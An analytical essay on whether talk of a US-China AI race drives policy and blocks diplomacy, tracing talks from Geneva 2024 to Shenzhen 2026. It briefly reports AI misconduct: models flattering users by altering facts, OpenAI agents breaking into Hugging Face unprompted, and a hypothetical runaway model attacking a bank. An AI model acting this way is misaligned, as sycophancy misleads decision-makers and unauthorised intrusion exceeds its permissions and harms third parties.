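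Kreps's historical example doesn't support developing AI faster either. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, but all of them happened after America had built the atomic bomb, so the bomb's arrival did not end the uncertainty about it. Satellites later reduced that uncertainty by letting each side count the other's missiles, which is an argument for openness. Governments could be more open about AI without developing it faster, and an intense race would give them more reason to hide their progress.

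AI advice might also reinforce leaders' mistakes. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the PLA's newspaper warned in June 2026 about models that alter the facts to suit a user's biases. If two governments consulted such models in a crisis, they could each become more confident in opposite beliefs. Kreps acknowledges that AI could amplify misperceptions, but thinks structured openness would help manage the risk.

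She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first", so she is not defending the race narrative.

### What the narrative could still change

Critics can accept that the rivalry is real and still blame the narrative for its form, its speed and the risks each side will take. The lack of a world government doesn't determine what states compete over or how hard. States respond to what they believe about a rival's intentions as well as to its power. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in the 1990s that the United States worried less about 500 British nuclear weapons than about five North Korean ones.

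The aims of the AI race are especially open to interpretation. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that neither government has decided whether winning means military superiority, economic dominance or a larger group of dependent allies. Washington has used different ideas of winning to justify opposite chip policies, which suggests that the rivalry alone does not dictate policy.

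Späth disagrees and calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for other countries. But he also finds that open models repeatedly catch up with the frontier within months. If that continues, being first is worth much less than his phrase suggests.

Exaggeration can also make a real capability more frightening. Ferguson thinks press reports about the war in Iran almost certainly overstated AI's importance and almost certainly alarmed America's adversaries. Beijing would have worried about American targeting software anyway, but exaggerated reports could lead it to respond faster or take greater risks.

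The United States and China also compete in electric cars, but without a finish line. Both governments have subsidised the industry, and in 2024 the Biden administration raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent. Nobody claims that the first country to build a certain car will dominate the world, and neither government has abandoned crash tests to get ahead. The comparison is imperfect because electric cars are less useful in war than AI, but it suggests that rivalry alone doesn't make governments accept extreme risks.

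### What a fair comparison would have to show

A fair comparison would remove only the belief that China is racing to AGI and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. It would keep the dispute over Taiwan, the trade conflict, the chip industry and the success of ChatGPT. Critics of the narrative would have to show that, without this belief, China would put less effort into AGI or the United States would develop AI more carefully. Those who think the narrative merely describes the rivalry would have to show that little would change.

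This can't be tested directly, but the military rivalry in AI came before the race narrative was well established. Later talk of a race may have intensified it. In 2014 the Pentagon announced a strategy of using robotics and autonomous systems to stay ahead of China and Russia. Chinese military writers studied it closely, and in October 2017 Xi told a Party congress to speed up military intelligentisation. At the time, the narrative of an AI race with China was only just taking hold in Washington, and the race to AGI did not become a common theme there until after 2022.

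Future events could be more revealing.

| Possible observation | View it would weaken | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington drops the race narrative, but China's work on AGI keeps growing at the same rate | The narrative drives China's effort | Washington has not dropped it |
| Beijing gathers its best chips for an AGI project after new American race talk, with no new chip rules or AI breakthrough | The narrative merely describes the rivalry | No visible project |
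| American companies stay equally hurried after binding rules slow all their domestic competitors | The companies race mainly against each other | No such federal rules |
| Both armed forces cut their AI programmes when officials stop expecting AGI soon | Military rivalry is separate from the race to AGI | Both are expanding their programmes |

Each observation could have another explanation. If American talk of a race stopped, China might keep expanding its work on AGI because it had already built the data centres, just as America kept building missiles after the missile gap proved false. American companies might keep rushing under domestic rules because they feared Moonshot as a commercial competitor, whatever they thought of the Chinese government.

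The new Congress could provide a partial test in 2027. If it passed binding safety rules but left military spending and chip controls alone, American policy would become less like a race to AGI, though the two countries would be no friendlier. If China then rushed to exploit the delay, that would support the fear that restraint invites exploitation. If China carried on as before, the case that haste is unavoidable would be weaker.

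## Has race talk prevented agreement between Washington and Beijing?

The US administration that promised global dominance in AI also opened a regular dialogue with Beijing about AI's risks. This is evidence against the claim that the race narrative locked the two countries into rivalry, because agreement on AI should then have become harder as the narrative spread. But most of what the two governments have agreed requires little of them, and some of it appears in only one side's account.

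| Occasion | What both governments put in writing | What only one side reports |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Officials exchanged views on AI risks | American complaints about Chinese misuse of AI; Chinese complaints about American restrictions |
| Biden–Xi meeting in Lima, November 2024 | People, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important |
| Chinese governance proposals, July 2025 | Nothing | China's plan for a new international AI organisation |
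| Beijing summit, May 2026 | A relationship of "strategic stability" | Each side's own idea of what that means |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | An American claim that both sides will call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | No specific commitment on AI | An American claim that people must take part in military decisions involving AI |

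### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Biden announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars the same day. The two governments held no second round of talks before he left office.

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the best-documented commitment of the period, because both governments included it in their published summaries. It was also easy to make, since the United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022 and neither country was known to want a computer to launch its missiles. The statement doesn't provide for inspections, and outsiders can't tell how much a president's advisers rely on AI for the warnings that come before a decision.

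The statement is still evidence that belief in a race doesn't rule out agreement. Axios reporters quoted by Transformer wrote that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior staff came back to China, and that the administration calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. Yet the same administration negotiated the statement with Beijing. In 2024 each country also co-sponsored the other's United Nations resolution on AI.

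### Rival plans in July 2025

The two governments' record on agreement was worst in Trump's first year back in office. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive AI that the United States refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In July the AI Action Plan told American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

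Three days after the White House published that plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. His government published 13 points on global AI governance, including common safety standards, a central role for the United Nations and help for developing countries. That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

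Race talk and diplomatic failure coincided most closely at this point. But Trump had ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office, so he would probably have rejected a UN-centred AI body whoever proposed it. China's offer was also not neutral, since it had suggested Shanghai as the new organisation's headquarters.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

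At the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the two countries agreed to launch new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) points out that nobody signed anything. The two governments also meant different things by "stability," according to Liu (2026), who compared their summaries in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and considers the ambiguity useful to both.

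The first session took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. It was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The visit produced the year's only detailed written commitments. Each government published its own list, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two passages on AI, which are almost identical, side by side. Both provide for a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", while Beijing expected it "in November".

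*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it AI throughout. The name matters little, but the mismatch is a reason for caution when one government describes what both have accepted. Chinese accounts call for similar caution. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Beijing's own summary said Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. A few days later, Beijing Review presented this as something both presidents had agreed on.

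The same caution applies to the most striking claim from Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. But *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him describing the agreement in three different ways in one television interview. He first said people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that a person must be involved before either side launches a major operation.

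These rules would be very different. Under the first, a person might have to take part each time a drone attacked a target. Under the last, a president who ordered an invasion could let the drones choose all their own targets, and both countries could keep their current plans for autonomous weapons.

The Chinese account doesn't show which version Xi accepted, or whether he accepted any of them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but presents this as his own view and does not mention military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance,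 reports that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence, without defining the term.

### What race talk has damaged

The most direct evidence of harm comes from the Shanghai conference where Li Qiang spoke. Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting there said the opening line of the AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Anyone in Beijing who opposes a safety rule can ask why China should accept limits when its rival has announced that it means to dominate. American opponents of regulation make the same argument about China.

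But this is one remark, reported second-hand, and a Chinese speaker at an international meeting had some reason to blame Washington. The Chinese government also endorsed common safety standards that week. The remark is good evidence that race talk hinders some Chinese safety advocates, but not that they lost any particular argument because of it.

American politicians have also been criticized for contact with Chinese researchers. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded group American Edge, said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Bessent wrote on X that the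 real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

Within about a week of the panel, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks, with Bessent leading the American side. So the attacks on Sanders did not stop the governments from considering talks, and Bessent himself had joined in the argument against foreign standards. It is easier to portray an opposition senator who meets Chinese scientists as naive than to say the same of officials who constantly promise to beat China. Richard Nixon's anti-communist record protected him in the same way when he went to Beijing in 1972. Race talk may therefore discourage informal contact while giving the people who use it more freedom to negotiate.

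Contacts between scientists show a similar split. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out sensitive technologies such as AI. American fears of technology theft, which are much older than the race narrative, explain much of the restriction. Outside government, Chinese and Western researchers kept meeting. Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the world's best-known computer scientists, were among the signatories of a joint statement in Shanghai in July 2025 on keeping advanced AI under human control.

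### Why the talks opened anyway

The American narrative did not soften, so a softer narrative cannot explain the dialogue. In September 2026, Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and in the same month he agreed to the incident channel. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes discussions that went on while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

Security worries fit the timing better. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Trump and Xi agreed to new talks the following month. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and by September the two governments had agreed on a channel for incidents. If a runaway American model broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing could easily take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning from Washington might prevent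 retaliation. No official has said the July break-in led to the channel, but it is the kind of event the channel would handle.

The narrowing capability gap is a less convincing explanation. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, and Berkowitz reads the September deal as an acknowledgement that China is a serious competitor. But the leaders had agreed in May to talk, two months before Kimi K3 came out. Chow says Washington faced three questions after K3, about access to American models, Chinese models in America and the spread of American technology abroad, and none concerned talks with Beijing. The talks also continued after the gap widened again. Bessent promoted them in a speech on 10 November, a day after Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

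Trade bargaining explains who holds the talks and when. The treasury secretary leads them for the United States, the first session took place within the trade consultations, and the September list also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. Both governments wanted a successful summit, and an AI dialogue was easy to announce. But trade bargaining doesn't explain why they chose a channel for incidents in particular. Trade was probably the occasion for the talks, but much of their content probably came from security worries.

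A government determined to win the race can still want such talks. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Bessent also sees no conflict between the dialogue and the race. In the interview about Shenzhen, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

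An incident channel is useful whether or not the two countries are racing, because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building missiles for decades. The channel is therefore weak evidence about whether race talk prevents agreements to slow down, which are the agreements we would expect it to obstruct most.

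On agreements to slow AI development, the record supports the critics. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no such commitment. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But he also dislikes regulation in general, and China did not intend to slow its progress, so an agreement to slow down might have failed even without race talk.

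### Does China mean it?

Xi called in both Washington and Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, and he has good reasons of his own to want that. His party censors the internet and values its officers' loyalty above almost everything else, so it does not want machines that ignore instructions. The Chinese government also requires security assessments of AI products at home, where they earn it no diplomatic credit.

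Cooperative language is useful to China too. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) interprets Xi's talk of strategic stability as an attempt to gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. The paper isn't specifically about AI, but its argument easily applies there, since chip controls are what China most wants removed. Proposals for an open, UN-centred system also appeal to developing countries that would like cheap Chinese models and resent being left out of decisions.

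State media tell a more combative story at home. Liu and Widder found articles on Xinhua's website that accused the United States of trying to strangle Chinese industry and said DeepSeek had broken through a technology blockade. Beijing has its own narrative of rivalry, then, but it is about overcoming American obstruction rather than reaching AGI first. In the English-language Beijing Review, by contrast, a contributor compares the rivalry to a security dilemma, which can escalate even if neither side wants it to. The comparison fits the chip dispute, but it is also convenient for China, because in his account the cycle starts with American restrictions.

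China's cooperative language is probably both sincere and strategic. Its leaders can fear an AI accident and also see that cooperation would help them catch up. The two motives are hard to separate because nothing China has proposed would require it to give up much. In September 2024 it declined to endorse a non-binding set of principles for military AI, drawn up at a summit in Seoul, that the United States and about 60 other countries supported. Accepting outside inspection of its largest data centres, or holding back the weights of a model that was dangerously good at cyberattacks, would be much better evidence of sincerity. The United States would do no better by this standard, since it has offered neither inspections nor a slowdown.

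### The dialogue in December 2026

The channel exists on paper, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not reveal who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant an alert. Whether such a line works depends on these details. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers, and Beijing refused.

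Bessent said in his November speech that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could matter more than the channel because it would give each government some idea of what the other considers dangerous. By early December, there seemed to be no public account of one, and no report of a separate November session of the dialogue. Bessent had presented the Shenzhen meeting as a way to advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count it as the exchange they had promised.

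Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the unfinished tariff deal, new American chip restrictions and political change in Washington could test the détente. The two presidents still met in Shenzhen on the day the latest chip rule took effect. A collapse of the trade talks would endanger the dialogue more, since its first session was part of those talks.
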